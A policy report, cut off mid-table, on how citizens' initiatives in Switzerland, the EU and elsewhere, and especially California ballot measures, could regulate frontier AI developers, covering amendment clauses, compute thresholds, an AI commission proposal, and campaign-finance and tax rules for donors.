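One Swiss initiative already covers AI companies. The Guido Fluri Foundation launched the Internet Initiative in March 2026 with support from politicians in six parties, from the right-wing Swiss People's Party to the Greens, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. *Initiative Internet* (Monney, 2026) reports that it had 100,000 signatures after nine months and that its committee plans to file them on December 16. If the federal authorities find enough of them valid, parliament will have until June 2029 to take a position. Voters might not decide until the spring of 2030, or 2031 if parliament takes an extra year.

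The official text, Internet-Initiative's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026), covers platforms, search engines and providers that generate content with AI. They would have to protect people from fundamental rights violations and cybercrime, prevent the spread of content that glorifies violence, and limit the risk that disinformation will manipulate democratic decisions. They would also have to investigate complaints free of charge and publicly report what they did.

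These duties would apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as providers of chatbots, but they deal with harmful content. The text does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or to protect models from theft. It also contains no penalties. Monney describes fines and, as a last resort, restrictions on access to a service, but parliament would have to write those into the later law.

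A second initiative, on digital security, is in circulation until December 2, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss people’s initiative calls for digital security*. It would make the federal government responsible for effective security in the digital space, a mandate too general to set specific requirements for AI developers.

A well-organized group can collect 100,000 signatures fairly easily, and organizers are allowed to pay collectors. The upper house of parliament declined to ban paid collection in September 2026, according to Kleinschmidt (2026) in *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*. But prosecutors have received complaints about forged signatures, including one covering about 21,000 signatures for five initiatives, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures*. A campaign also needs a safety margin. One food initiative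 failed in 2026 after a recount found it about 5,000 signatures short, as Lercher describes in *Plötzlich fehlen 5000 Unterschriften*.

### Who may pay for a Swiss campaign

Swiss campaigns are cheap by Californian standards. Swissinfo's *What role does money play in Swiss politics?* reports that donors declared CHF31 million for all referendum campaigns in 2024. Uber and its allies spent $200 million on Proposition 22 alone. The true Swiss total is higher, because campaigns with budgets under CHF50,000 do not have to report. Donations have no upper limit.

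However, most American donors cannot give to Swiss campaigns. Article 76h of the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, in droit-bilingue.ch's translation, bars campaigns from accepting donations from abroad. It exempts Swiss citizens living abroad, so a Swiss engineer at an AI company in San Francisco could give any amount. A donor who qualifies may want to ask a Swiss lawyer whether the local subsidiaries of American AI companies may also contribute. If they may, the ban might restrict a measure's supporters more than its opponents.

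A Swiss law would have some effect on frontier developers, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich and the law could regulate their work there. But Switzerland has only about nine million people, so a company that found the rules too costly could withdraw its products and lose little.

### The European Citizens' Initiative

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU has about 450 million people, and few AI companies would want to leave its market, so a stronger EU law would matter far more to developers than a Swiss one. But EU citizens can only request such a law, not pass it by popular vote.

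Organizers of a European Citizens' Initiative have a year to collect one million signatures. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* explains that they must also reach a minimum in at least seven of the 27 member states, and that each country's minimum depends on its number of seats in the European Parliament. The minimum is currently about 4,300 in Malta and 69,000 in Germany. If they succeed, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must meet them and publish a reply within six months. It may decline to propose anything, and any law it does propose still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

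Few petitions get that far. The Commission registered 37 from 2020 to 2023 and answered six. The best-known failure on AI is the petition against biometric mass surveillance, such as tracking people in public with facial recognition. The Commission told its organizers in November 2020 that it could not register the whole proposal, then registered a version in January 2021 (European Commission, 2021). The pandemic made it hard to collect signatures in the street. Reclaim Your Face, the coalition behind the petition, later trained more than 80 volunteers but ended with only around 80,000 signatures.

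The coalition still got part of what it wanted. The AI Act of 2024 restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. The European Parliament had voted for a stricter ban, but governments weakened it. The petition may have helped draw attention to the issue, but its supporters were also lobbying legislators directly, and a petition with less than a tenth of the required signatures probably had little influence by itself.

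Even a petition with a million signatures may not produce a law. "End the Cage Age", a petition to ban cages for farm animals, collected about 1.4 million. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. "Stop Destroying Videogames", a petition for publishers to keep games playable after they end support, had almost 1.3 million valid signatures by early 2026. Its organizers were entitled to a formal reply, but the Commission did not have to propose a bill.

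A new petition deals with AI directly, though not with its most serious risks. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens push for sovereign AI governance with proposed “.IA” digital domain* (2026) reports that the Commission registered it in October. Its organizers want places to test ethical AI, a framework for "high-trust digital spaces", and talks to reserve ".IA" as an internet domain.

The European Citizens' Initiative is the only procedure in the table that clearly allows American funding. EU rules require organizers to disclose sponsors who give more than €500, but do not ban foreign sponsors. A campaign against large technology companies would probably still draw criticism if Americans paid for most of it.

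### Italy, Taiwan and the German states

Italians can vote to repeal a law if 500,000 voters request it, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. Opponents can therefore defeat a repeal by persuading people not to vote. In 2011 turnout was about 55 percent and voters blocked a return to nuclear power. In June 2025 only about 30 percent voted on five questions about labor law and citizenship, so none passed. A repeal vote could remove parts of Italy's 2025 AI law, but it could not add duties for frontier developers or change the EU's AI Act. Italy bars political parties from taking money from most foreign companies, and a donor would need legal advice on whether any similar limit covers a referendum committee.

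Taiwan's procedure is more useful in theory because voters can approve the principle of a new law, after which the government must draft a bill and the legislature must act on it. Organizers need signatures from 1.5 percent of the electorate, or about 290,000 people. The harder requirement is that a quarter of all eligible voters must vote yes. In August 2025, 74 percent of voters supported restarting a nuclear plant, but their 4.3 million votes fell short of the five million required. Taiwan has no leading frontier AI developer, but it makes most of the advanced chips that these developers use, so a vote on chip production or exports could affect them. Campaigns may not accept foreign donations.

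Germany has no national initiative, but its states do. In October 2025 Hamburg's voters passed a binding law that requires the city to become climate neutral by 2040. In 2021 a majority in Berlin voted to take over the apartments of large landlords, but the proposal only asked the city's government to prepare a law, and four years later the government had not carried out the takeover. States run the police and schools, so a state vote could restrict their use of facial recognition or chatbots. It could not regulate how companies train frontier models, which falls under EU and federal law. Limits on foreign donations vary by state. Swissinfo reports a €1,000 limit for Germany, but that figure comes from data on political parties and may not apply to initiatives.

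### Where binding AI rules are possible

Switzerland is the most likely of these places to impose new binding duties on AI companies by popular vote. The Internet Initiative already has cross-party support, and even if it loses, parliament may pass some of its demands as a counterproposal. Taiwan could also produce a binding rule, but five million yes votes would be hard to get for a technical AI proposal. The German states can bind their own agencies, and Italian voters can only remove rules.

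The European Citizens' Initiative is mainly a way to put an issue on the European Commission's agenda. It could be worth a modest sum to a donor who already works with European groups and wants the Commission to take a public position on frontier AI. The donor would be paying for publicity for a policy and could not count on it becoming law.

The same money would probably do more in California. Americans can legally fund a campaign there, voters can write the law themselves, and the state has direct authority over most of the leading developers. A Swiss citizen who wants rules on AI content has more reason to give at home, but the vote wouldn't happen until about 2030.

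## Drafting a measure that can survive fast technical change

California has the most authority over AI developers, but mistakes in a California initiative are unusually hard to fix, both before and after the vote.

### Who can change an initiated statute

*Article II, Section 10(c)* of the California Constitution limits the legislature's power to correct an initiative. A bill that amends or repeals an initiated statute takes effect only if voters approve it, unless the initiative permits changes without their approval. Voters adopted an early version of this rule in 1946, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Legislative Alteration of Voter-Approved Initiatives Amendment (1946)*.

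The rule also applies to bills that never mention the initiative. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* explains that any statute operating within an initiative's scope counts as an amendment, although the state Supreme Court has left the legislature free to act on related but distinct subjects. A broadly worded AI measure could therefore cast legal doubt on later bills that its drafters would have welcomed.

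The medical cannabis initiative of 1996 had no amendment clause. In 2003 the legislature tried to clarify it by limiting how much cannabis a patient could have. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the limits could not restrict the defense that voters had given patients. The ruling protected patients from a restriction voters had not approved, but it also left patients and police without a clear standard.

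Most initiatives now include an amendment clause. The table compares the main types.

| Amendment clause | Example | Votes needed (Assembly, Senate) | Can the legislature weaken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medical cannabis, 1996 | A new statewide vote | No |
| Two-thirds, to further the purposes | Proposition 51 on liability, 1986 | 54 of 80, 27 of 40 | Only if courts accept that the change furthers the purposes |
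| Simple majority | Common Sense Media's first measure, 2025 | 41 of 80, 21 of 40 | Yes, by ordinary bill |
| Simple majority, consistent with the purposes | Proposition 24 on privacy, 2020 | 41 of 80, 21 of 40 | Only if courts accept that the change furthers the purposes |

Requiring a supermajority to amend a law protects it from its opponents, but also lets them block improvements. Under a two-thirds rule, 27 Assembly members or 14 senators can block a correction. Proposition 22, the gig companies' measure, required seven-eighths.

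A purpose requirement works differently because courts enforce it. Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance measure, let the legislature pass amendments by two-thirds vote, but only if they furthered its purposes. The legislature later exempted surety insurance from the measure's rate controls and declared that the exemption furthered those purposes. The state Supreme Court disagreed and struck down the exemption in 1995.

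Drafters can also slow the legislature without raising the number of votes needed to amend the measure. Civil Code section 1431.4, the amendment clause of Proposition 51, requires the final text of an amending bill to be available to the news media at least 20 days before each house passes it. A similar wait would make it harder for AI companies to get the measure weakened in the last days of a session.

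### Proposition 24 and the privacy agency

Proposition 24 is the best California precedent for a technology law written with later changes in mind. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had used an earlier initiative to get the legislature to pass a privacy law in 2018, and he feared that business lobbyists would weaken it. Proposition 24 strengthened the law and passed with 56 percent of the vote. It let the legislature amend the law by simple majority, as long as the changes furthered the measure's purposes.

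The measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board and at least $10 million a year from the state's general fund. It directed the agency to write detailed rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions, so the statute did not have to define every technology.

Lawmakers have since used the amendment clause to update the law without a statewide vote. In 2024 they added data from the brain and nervous system to the list of sensitive information, and made clear that the law covers personal information in AI systems that can output it. In 2025 they required web browsers to offer a setting that lets users tell sites not to sell or share their data.

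The agency was supposed to adopt its first rules by July 2022 but did not finish them until March 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that voters had meant companies to have a year between the final rules and enforcement. A trial judge agreed and postponed enforcement of the new rules to March 2024. An appeals court reversed the ruling weeks before the delay would have ended. The measure could have prevented the dispute with a sentence on what should happen if the rules were late.

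The rules on automated decisions were not finished until September 2025. Businesses and Governor Newsom objected to early drafts, and the agency's board removed explicit references to AI and narrowed the range of technology the rules covered. The amendment clause limited how the legislature could change the law, but it did not stop companies from lobbying the agency.

### How tightly to lock an AI law

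The case for a strong lock is that lobbying continues after an election, while public attention fades. AI companies helped defeat AB 1064 even while chatbots were in the news. If the legislature cannot weaken a law, AI companies have to pay for another statewide campaign to change it, and SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* notes that the electorate then has the final say.

The case against limiting legislative amendments is that the limits also protect the drafters' mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes a dilemma for AI policy in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. An initiative makes entrenchment worse because the legislature may be unable to remove an ineffective rule.

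Proposition 24's clause is probably the best compromise for frontier AI, but the measure should also state that correcting a technical definition furthers its purposes, even if fewer models end up covered. Otherwise, if the measure accidentally covered harmless university research, a court might decide that a bill to exempt that research did not further the purpose of safety, because it would narrow the law. Drafters can still require a two-thirds vote for changes to the main duties and penalties.

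### A law fixed at 10^26 operations

Suppose that in 2024 Californians had passed a law requiring an independent audit before the release of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps). That threshold would have seemed reasonable. California and New York use it in their frontier AI laws, while the EU uses 10^25, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

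By December 2026, the law would not have covered many of the models it was meant for. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that month that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, quotes Anthropic's statement that "in many cases they used considerably less".

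The law might still have covered some models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations, while several of its Opus models used less. If he is right, Anthropic could have released strong Opus models without an audit. A developer whose models all stayed below that threshold would have had no duties under the law.

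Outsiders would also have struggled to tell which models the law covered. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, which was at least three times too high if the models were below the law's threshold. A regulator could not rely on public estimates, so it would need the power to inspect training records.

Even a threshold that is right when the text becomes final can be wrong by election day. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 let each unit of computing do about three times as much. If that happened every year, a capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in September 2027 would take about 0.9 × 10^26 by the vote in November 2028, and would fall outside the law before the law took effect.

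A lower threshold would help for a while. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that the gap was less than tenfold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sacks's objection about smaller developers is stronger, because more of them will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

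SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold, but the threshold is a much smaller problem there because the law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. The legislature can adopt those updates by ordinary bill. An initiative that copied the number without a good amendment clause would lose that flexibility.

### Other ways to decide which models are covered

The most direct alternative is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. It would catch a dangerous model even if a company had trained it cheaply. But a fixed test can become useless too. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that models can hardly score above 93 percent on MMLU, a widely used AI exam, because about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors. Models were already scoring about 90 percent by 2025, so a law triggered by large gains on MMLU would never apply again.

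OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A law that used only pretraining loss could therefore miss large improvements from that stage.

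A revenue test is easier to check and would go out of date more slowly. SB 53 already uses annual revenue above $500 million to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but not whether its models are dangerous. The test would miss a well-funded laboratory that develops a powerful model and sells nothing.

A threshold set by an agency can combine these tests and change with the evidence. But the agency can be slow, short of experts or too close to the industry, as the privacy agency's record partly shows. An agency-set threshold is still the best choice for frontier AI, provided the measure sets an interim threshold and limits which companies the agency can cover. The measure can use company size to determine which companies are subject to the law, and let the agency decide which of their models need scrutiny.

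California officials now favor something similar. In November 2026 the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing and be able to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. The legislature could act on these recommendations in 2028, after the text of that year's measure was final, so drafters should plan for the possibility that a similar agency already exists when people vote.

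Newsom also signed bills in 2026 on independent organizations that verify AI safety and on a state registry of AI auditors. A measure could use these auditors instead of creating its own system, much as Proposition 12 relied on the egg industry's guidelines.

### The AI Safety Commission measure

Alexander Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), filed as measure 25-0034, is the most detailed attempt so far to write an adaptable AI law for the ballot. Oldham withdrew it, but the 28-page text is still useful to anyone drafting a similar measure.

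The measure covered only companies that met three conditions. A company had to have its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. It had to meet two of six tests of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion or yearly AI research spending above $500 million. It also had to control a system above a "Frontier Capability Threshold".

The size tests would have covered rich laboratories with no revenue. But the California workforce requirement would have excluded any developer that only sold its models there, however many Californians used them. Developers could have escaped the law by moving staff out of the state, although the measure would have required 90 days' notice before they moved their main research operations.

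The commission would have set the capability threshold itself, considering factors such as professional exam results, computing power and how long a system could work without help. It would have had to review the threshold every year, and within 90 days if new capabilities made it inadequate. Four of the seven commissioners could have started an emergency review, and any resulting change would have expired after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal process. Newly covered companies would have had 90 days to comply.

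Until the commission had its own definition, a system qualified if it met any one of three tests:

- More than 10^26 operations in training.
- Passing scores in at least three of five professional fields, including law, medicine and accounting.
- More than 48 hours of autonomous work on complex tasks.

The alternatives would have helped with the Claude models that used fewer than 10^26 operations. But the exam test was probably too broad, since leading models had passed such exams years earlier. The autonomy test was odd because a better model might finish the same work in an hour and so never run for 48 hours.

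The interim threshold also had a gap. It would have expired 150 days after the commission began work, except for companies already registered under it. If the commission's own definition was late, as the privacy agency's rules were, an unregistered company could have argued that no threshold applied to it.

### What the commission could order

The filed text gave the commission a narrower power than news coverage described, which was the power to slow or stop AI development. Companies had to notify the commission before a "capability expansion", a change that materially increased the risk of harm. A company the commission had certified as following the best demonstrated practices could go ahead after 14 days unless there was an emergency. Others had to wait 45 days, and the commission could then delay them for up to 180 more.

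The commission could issue a delay only if it found that a certified company had already shown that better protection was feasible. It could not delay the whole industry. The feasibility requirement would have encouraged developers to copy the safest among them, but it was a serious weakness for catastrophic risk, because if no company knew how to control a dangerous capability, the commission could not have used an ordinary delay order against any of them.

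Emergency orders required substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, imminent loss of human control, or active efforts to get around safety controls. They did not require a comparison with a safer competitor. The interim definition of catastrophic harm included an imminent likelihood of ten deaths. An order lasted 14 days, and after a hearing the commission could extend it for up to 60 days.

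Another clause barred the commission from making approval depend on changes to how a company trained a model, unless the training took place in California on Californian infrastructure or used Californians' data illegally. A developer with its researchers in San Francisco and its data center in Texas could have used this clause to resist such a condition.

The penalties were much heavier than those in the children's measure. A company that defied a delay or emergency order faced a fine of up to 20 percent of its California revenue during the violation, and executives could go to prison for some deliberate violations.

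The Legislative Analyst's Office concluded in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by fees, assessments and penalties on the companies. The yearly assessment could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue, up to $20 million, so the cap would apply from $4 billion in revenue. The analyst also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California, with uncertain effects on tax revenue. Those changes could also have reduced the commission's budget, which would have depended on a few large companies staying in the state.

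Oldham's amendment clause required a two-thirds vote of each house and allowed only changes that furthered the measure's purposes. Voters had to approve any amendment that narrowed coverage or reduced the commission's authority. But the commission itself could raise the threshold for coverage, so that fewer systems were covered. This allowed sensible corrections, but it would also have made commission appointments a major target for lobbying.

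### Rival measures

When two approved measures conflict, the one with more yes votes normally overrides only the conflicting provisions of the other, but courts sometimes go further. Ballotpedia describes a ruling that when two measures each create a comprehensive scheme on the same subject, only the one with more yes votes takes effect. The court worried that a mixture of the two might not be what voters intended. In Oregon in 1908, rival groups of salmon fishers each put a measure on the ballot to restrict the other. Both passed, and together they nearly shut down fishing on the Columbia River.

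Some drafters add a clause that voids rival measures outright, as Common Sense Media and OpenAI originally did. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that their clauses covered any other measure related to AI safety on the same ballot. If the children's measure had won more votes than Oldham's, its supporters could have argued that it canceled the commission, even though the two measures dealt with largely different risks.

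Oldham's measure had no such clause, which left any conflict to the courts. A better approach is to list the specific duties that would conflict and let everything else take effect. The text can also provide that the losing measure takes effect if a court later strikes down the rival that won more votes.

### Severability and start dates

A severability clause asks courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. California courts check whether the invalid part can be separated from the rest in wording and function, and whether voters would have wanted the rest without it. The clause helps, but it cannot preserve provisions that make no sense on their own.

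Oldham's measure listed core provisions that should survive if a court struck down other parts, including registration, the risk of physical harm and the penalties. The list left out the section on delay and emergency orders. Without that section, the commission could still have registered companies and fined them, but it could not have issued those orders or fined companies for defying them. Drafters should decide which powers the agency needs to be useful, and write each so that it can operate alone.

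The measure's start date was also wrong: the day after voters approved it. Under the constitution, a measure takes effect on the fifth day after the Secretary of State files the official statement of the vote, which usually happens more than a month after the election. A measure's duties may begin later than that, but not earlier. Oldham could have corrected the date until January 5, 2026, when he filed his amended text.

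A delayed start gives an agency time to hire staff and write rules. Most of Proposition 24 became operative more than two years after the vote, which would be a very long time for frontier AI. A measure could start simple duties at once, such as registration and protection for employees who report dangers, and give companies longer to prepare for audits. It should state whether each duty takes effect only once the agency has written its rules.

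### How the ballot title affects the text

Oldham's name for the act included "worker protection", but the attorney general titled it "Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies", according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The summary began with a new state agency and ended with its cost.

A measure's text can still influence its summary. Oldham put job losses first among five kinds of harm, and the summary listed them first too. Because companies would fund the commission, voters could also read in the summary that new revenue would generally cover the costs. Drafters therefore have a reason to include popular subjects and a source of funding.

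Popular additions can make the law worse, because each one brings another duty to define and defend and may make the measure violate the single-subject rule. Oldham's text describes its five kinds of harm, from job losses to concentrated power, as forms of "a single phenomenon", presumably to meet that rule. A measure limited to catastrophic risk would be easier to defend, though probably less popular with voters. Before filing, proponents can write several plausible summaries of about 100 words, including an unfriendly one, and test them in polls.

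### A drafting checklist

| Drafting choice | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Allow amendments by simple majority if they further the stated purposes | Only a new statewide vote can fix a mistake |
| Provide that correcting technical definitions furthers the purposes | A court strikes down a sensible correction because it narrows the law |
| Keep general goals such as economic growth out of the purposes | Companies use those goals to challenge stronger rules |
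| Use size to choose companies and an agency's threshold to choose models | Developers reach the frontier with less computing and escape the law |
| Keep the interim threshold until the agency's own takes effect | Late rules leave some companies uncovered |
| Cover companies that sell in California as well as those that do research there | Developers avoid the law by moving staff |
| Let the agency act when every company has the same weakness | No company can be delayed because none is safer |
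| Guarantee some state funding alongside company fees | The agency loses its budget when a large company leaves |
| List the specific duties that conflict with a rival measure | A measure on a different AI risk cancels this one |
| Make each essential power able to operate alone | One court defeat leaves an agency with nothing to enforce |
| Give each duty its own start date, and state whether it waits for rules | Companies win a delay because the agency is late |
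| Poll likely official summaries before filing | Donors discover after paying for the drafting that the title loses votes |

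## Campaign finance and tax rules for donors

Once sponsors have the text of an initiative, they can accept gifts of any size to campaign for it. In 2026 one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, but could give $100 million to a ballot measure committee. California requires the committee to disclose such gifts, and the donor's tax bill depends heavily on which organization receives the money.

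### Why there are no limits

The Supreme Court allows limits on contributions to candidates because someone who wins office can repay a donor with favors. Two cases established that this reasoning does not apply to ballot measures.

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for a corporation to campaign on a ballot measure that did not materially affect its business. Two banks and three companies had wanted to spend money against a 1976 measure to allow a graduated income tax. Massachusetts argued that corporate money would drown out ordinary citizens, but the Court said the state had no evidence of this. It also held that a public vote on an issue does not carry the risk of corruption found in candidate elections. In a footnote quoted by the Federal Election Commission (FEC),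 the Court explained that the concern in candidate elections was "political debts", which a ballot measure cannot incur.

In *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the size of gifts. Berkeley, California, limited gifts to ballot measure committees to $250. A group opposing rent control raised more than $108,000 from about 1,300 contributors, nine of whom gave more than the limit, and the city ordered it to hand over the $18,600 excess. The Court struck down the limit, noting that a rich person acting alone could spend any amount, so the limit restricted only people who pooled their money. Voters could also judge the funders, because Berkeley published contributors' names before the election.

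Both rulings depended partly on a lack of evidence. Justice Marshall wrote that he would have voted to uphold Berkeley's limit if the city had shown that large gifts undermined confidence in government. A state could try again with better evidence, but the Court has since become more hostile to campaign finance limits, so donors can plan on facing none.

The claim that donations to ballot measures cannot corrupt anyone is weaker when a politician leads the campaign. *How Much Does Money Matter in Direct Democracy?* (De Figueiredo, 2005) describes activists' argument that candidates' close ties to initiatives create the same corrupting influence as gifts to the candidates. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-05* (2024), issued in response to a Nevada abortion rights group, allowed federal candidates to raise money for a state measure without federal limits. *A Lookback at the Federal Election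 Commission in 2024*, by the law firm Holtzman Vogel, notes that this applies even when the candidate and the measure are on the same ballot, if state law permits it. A member of Congress could ask an AI company employee to give $20 million to a measure, and might well be grateful to the donor.

Political committees known as super PACs can also take unlimited gifts, but they may not coordinate their spending with a candidate, whereas a measure's donors can help plan the campaign they are paying for. The First Amendment protects a campaign's right to pay people to collect signatures.

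### What California requires campaigns to disclose

California relies on disclosure. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the regulator to which OpenAI complained about Alexander Oldham, enforces the rules.

A group becomes a ballot measure committee when it receives $2,000 in a calendar year to qualify, pass or defeat a measure, according to the FPPC's *Ballot Measure Committees* (2024), a manual for campaigns. Its reporting duties begin when the proponents start circulating petitions, and it must then name earlier donors who knew what their money was for. It does not have to report what it spent on drafting the text or on polls to test whether a measure was feasible, unless it uses the poll results to persuade voters. Donors can therefore explore an idea privately, but those who fund the campaign early can expect to be named later.

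The table shows the main rules for a committee that works mostly on one state measure.

| Event | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The committee has raised $2,000 and circulation has begun | It registers with the Secretary of State | 10 days |
| It receives $5,000 or more from a donor before the last 90 days | It reports the gift | 10 days |
| It receives $1,000 or more from a donor in the last 90 days | It reports the gift | 24 hours |
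| It has raised $1 million | It gives the FPPC a list of its ten largest contributors | The FPPC posts the list within 48 hours |
| A donor has given $10,000 or more | The donor files separate reports | Depends on the date of the gift |

The last 90 days before the November 2028 election begin on August 9. Committees also file regular statements of all the money they raise and spend. The same rules apply to opponents, so a campaign can track the money the other side raises as it comes in.

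Advertisements must name the committee's three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. In an example in the FPPC manual, a woman who gave $55,000 is named beside a foundation that gave $75,000. An organization that provides at least 80 percent of a committee's money counts as its sponsor, and the committee's name must include the sponsor's name. Individuals never count as sponsors, however much they give.

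Campaign reports also list individual donors' employers. These disclosures could hurt an AI measure funded by employees of one developer, because opponents could present it as an attack on that company's competitors. A campaign can reduce the problem by recruiting large donors from outside the industry, but it cannot legally hide where the money came from.

### Money that passes through a nonprofit

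In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit gave $11 million to a California committee campaigning on two ballot measures. The money had passed through other nonprofits, so voters could not tell who originally gave it. California later fined two of the groups a total of $1 million, and in 2014 its legislature tightened the rules.

A nonprofit must register as a committee if it spends more than $50,000 on California campaigns in 12 months, or more than $100,000 in four years, according to the FPPC's *Multipurpose Organization Reporting Political Spending Fact Sheet* (2020). It must also register if it receives $2,000 that donors intended for such campaigns. It must then name the donors who gave for campaigns or knew that the nonprofit might spend their money on them.

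If those gifts do not cover the spending, the nonprofit attributes the rest to its donors, starting with the most recent. Suppose one donor gives a group $20 million for general purposes in June, another gives $5 million in August, and the group spends $15 million on a measure in September. It would report $5 million from the August donor and $10 million from the June donor, even if neither had the measure in mind.

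Donors can avoid this by prohibiting, in writing, political use of their gifts. Someone who wants to support a group's technical research but not its ballot campaign should set this restriction before giving. The rules also exempt most private foundation grants that comply with federal lobbying limits.

### Foreign donors

Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving money in connection with an election, but the FEC reads this as covering only elections for office. The most important case came from Montana, where an Australian mining company helped fund the successful opposition to a 2018 measure on mining permits. In 2021 the FEC held that the ban did not apply, according to Ballotpedia. Commissioner Ellen Weintraub disagreed, writing in *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub* that the commission had never before voted to allow foreign donations to a measure committee.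 MultiState (2021) explains that the FEC has applied the ban where a candidate is "inextricably linked" to the committee. The FEC has since asked Congress to ban foreign spending on measures.

Some states have banned foreign money in ballot measure campaigns without waiting for Congress to act. Ohio's 2024 ban covers even lawful permanent residents, and Kansas and Missouri passed bans in 2025. Some of these laws also restrict money from nonprofits with foreign donors. The Missouri Times' *Freedom Principle MO files complaint alleging campaign finance violations* describes a complaint alleging that two measure committees took foreign-linked money through an American fund. A national donor network should therefore check where its members' money came from before it gives in these states.

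California already barred foreign governments, foreign companies and most foreigners abroad from funding ballot measures. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 953, which extends the ban to foreign nationals inside the country (Office of Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco, *Governor Newsom Signs Legislation to Protect California Ballot Measures from Foreign Influence*, 2025). Permanent residents and people protected by Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals may still give, but people on temporary work visas, including many AI researchers, may not. A campaign that raises money from AI company employees should ask about each donor's immigration status.

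The ban may not survive a legal challenge. The Assembly Committee on Elections notes in *AB 953* (2025) that federal courts have upheld a ban on foreign gifts to candidates but do not appear to have ruled on a ban for ballot measures. A state appeals court in Washington upheld a law that covers both.

As of April 2025, California had brought only one case over foreign money in a measure campaign. It involved a 2012 Los Angeles County measure on adult films and led to $61,500 in fines. A donor can now face a criminal charge and a fine equal to the gift. Proposition 4 would have allowed fines of up to three times the gift (FPPC, *Sections of the Political Reform Act with a Future Operative Date*, 2026), but voters rejected it in November 2026 (Yu, *Prop. 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding*, 2026).

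### How tax law treats support for a measure

Federal tax law treats campaigning for a ballot measure as lobbying, not electioneering, because voters act as legislators when they decide on a law. This matters most to charities, which may lobby within limits but may not support or oppose candidates at all.

A public charity can choose a lobbying cap based on its yearly budget under section 501(h) of the tax code. It may spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. Appeals to voters about a ballot measure count as direct lobbying, so a charity can spend the full amount on them; a lower cap applies to urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its cap pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and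 it can lose its exemption if it regularly spends more than 150 percent of the cap. Charities that do not choose the cap must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, a vague standard that is risky for a large campaign.

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, faces a 20 percent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and a much larger tax if it does not correct the mistake. It can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. It can also pay for balanced research, such as a study of how to define a frontier model.

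A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit to advance its social purpose. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it, but they owe no gift tax on them. Large ballot spending usually goes through these groups, which helps explain why the Open Philanthropy Action Fund supported Proposition 12.

Individuals cannot deduct gifts to a ballot measure campaign, and companies cannot deduct what they spend on one as a business expense. AI companies opposing a measure therefore have no tax advantage over its supporters.

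### A $20 million gift through each vehicle

Suppose an employee of a publicly traded AI company wants to use $20 million of shares to support a ballot measure in 2028. The employee is a US citizen living in California who has held the shares for more than a year and paid almost nothing for them.

| What the employee does | Available for the measure | Tax result for the employee | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
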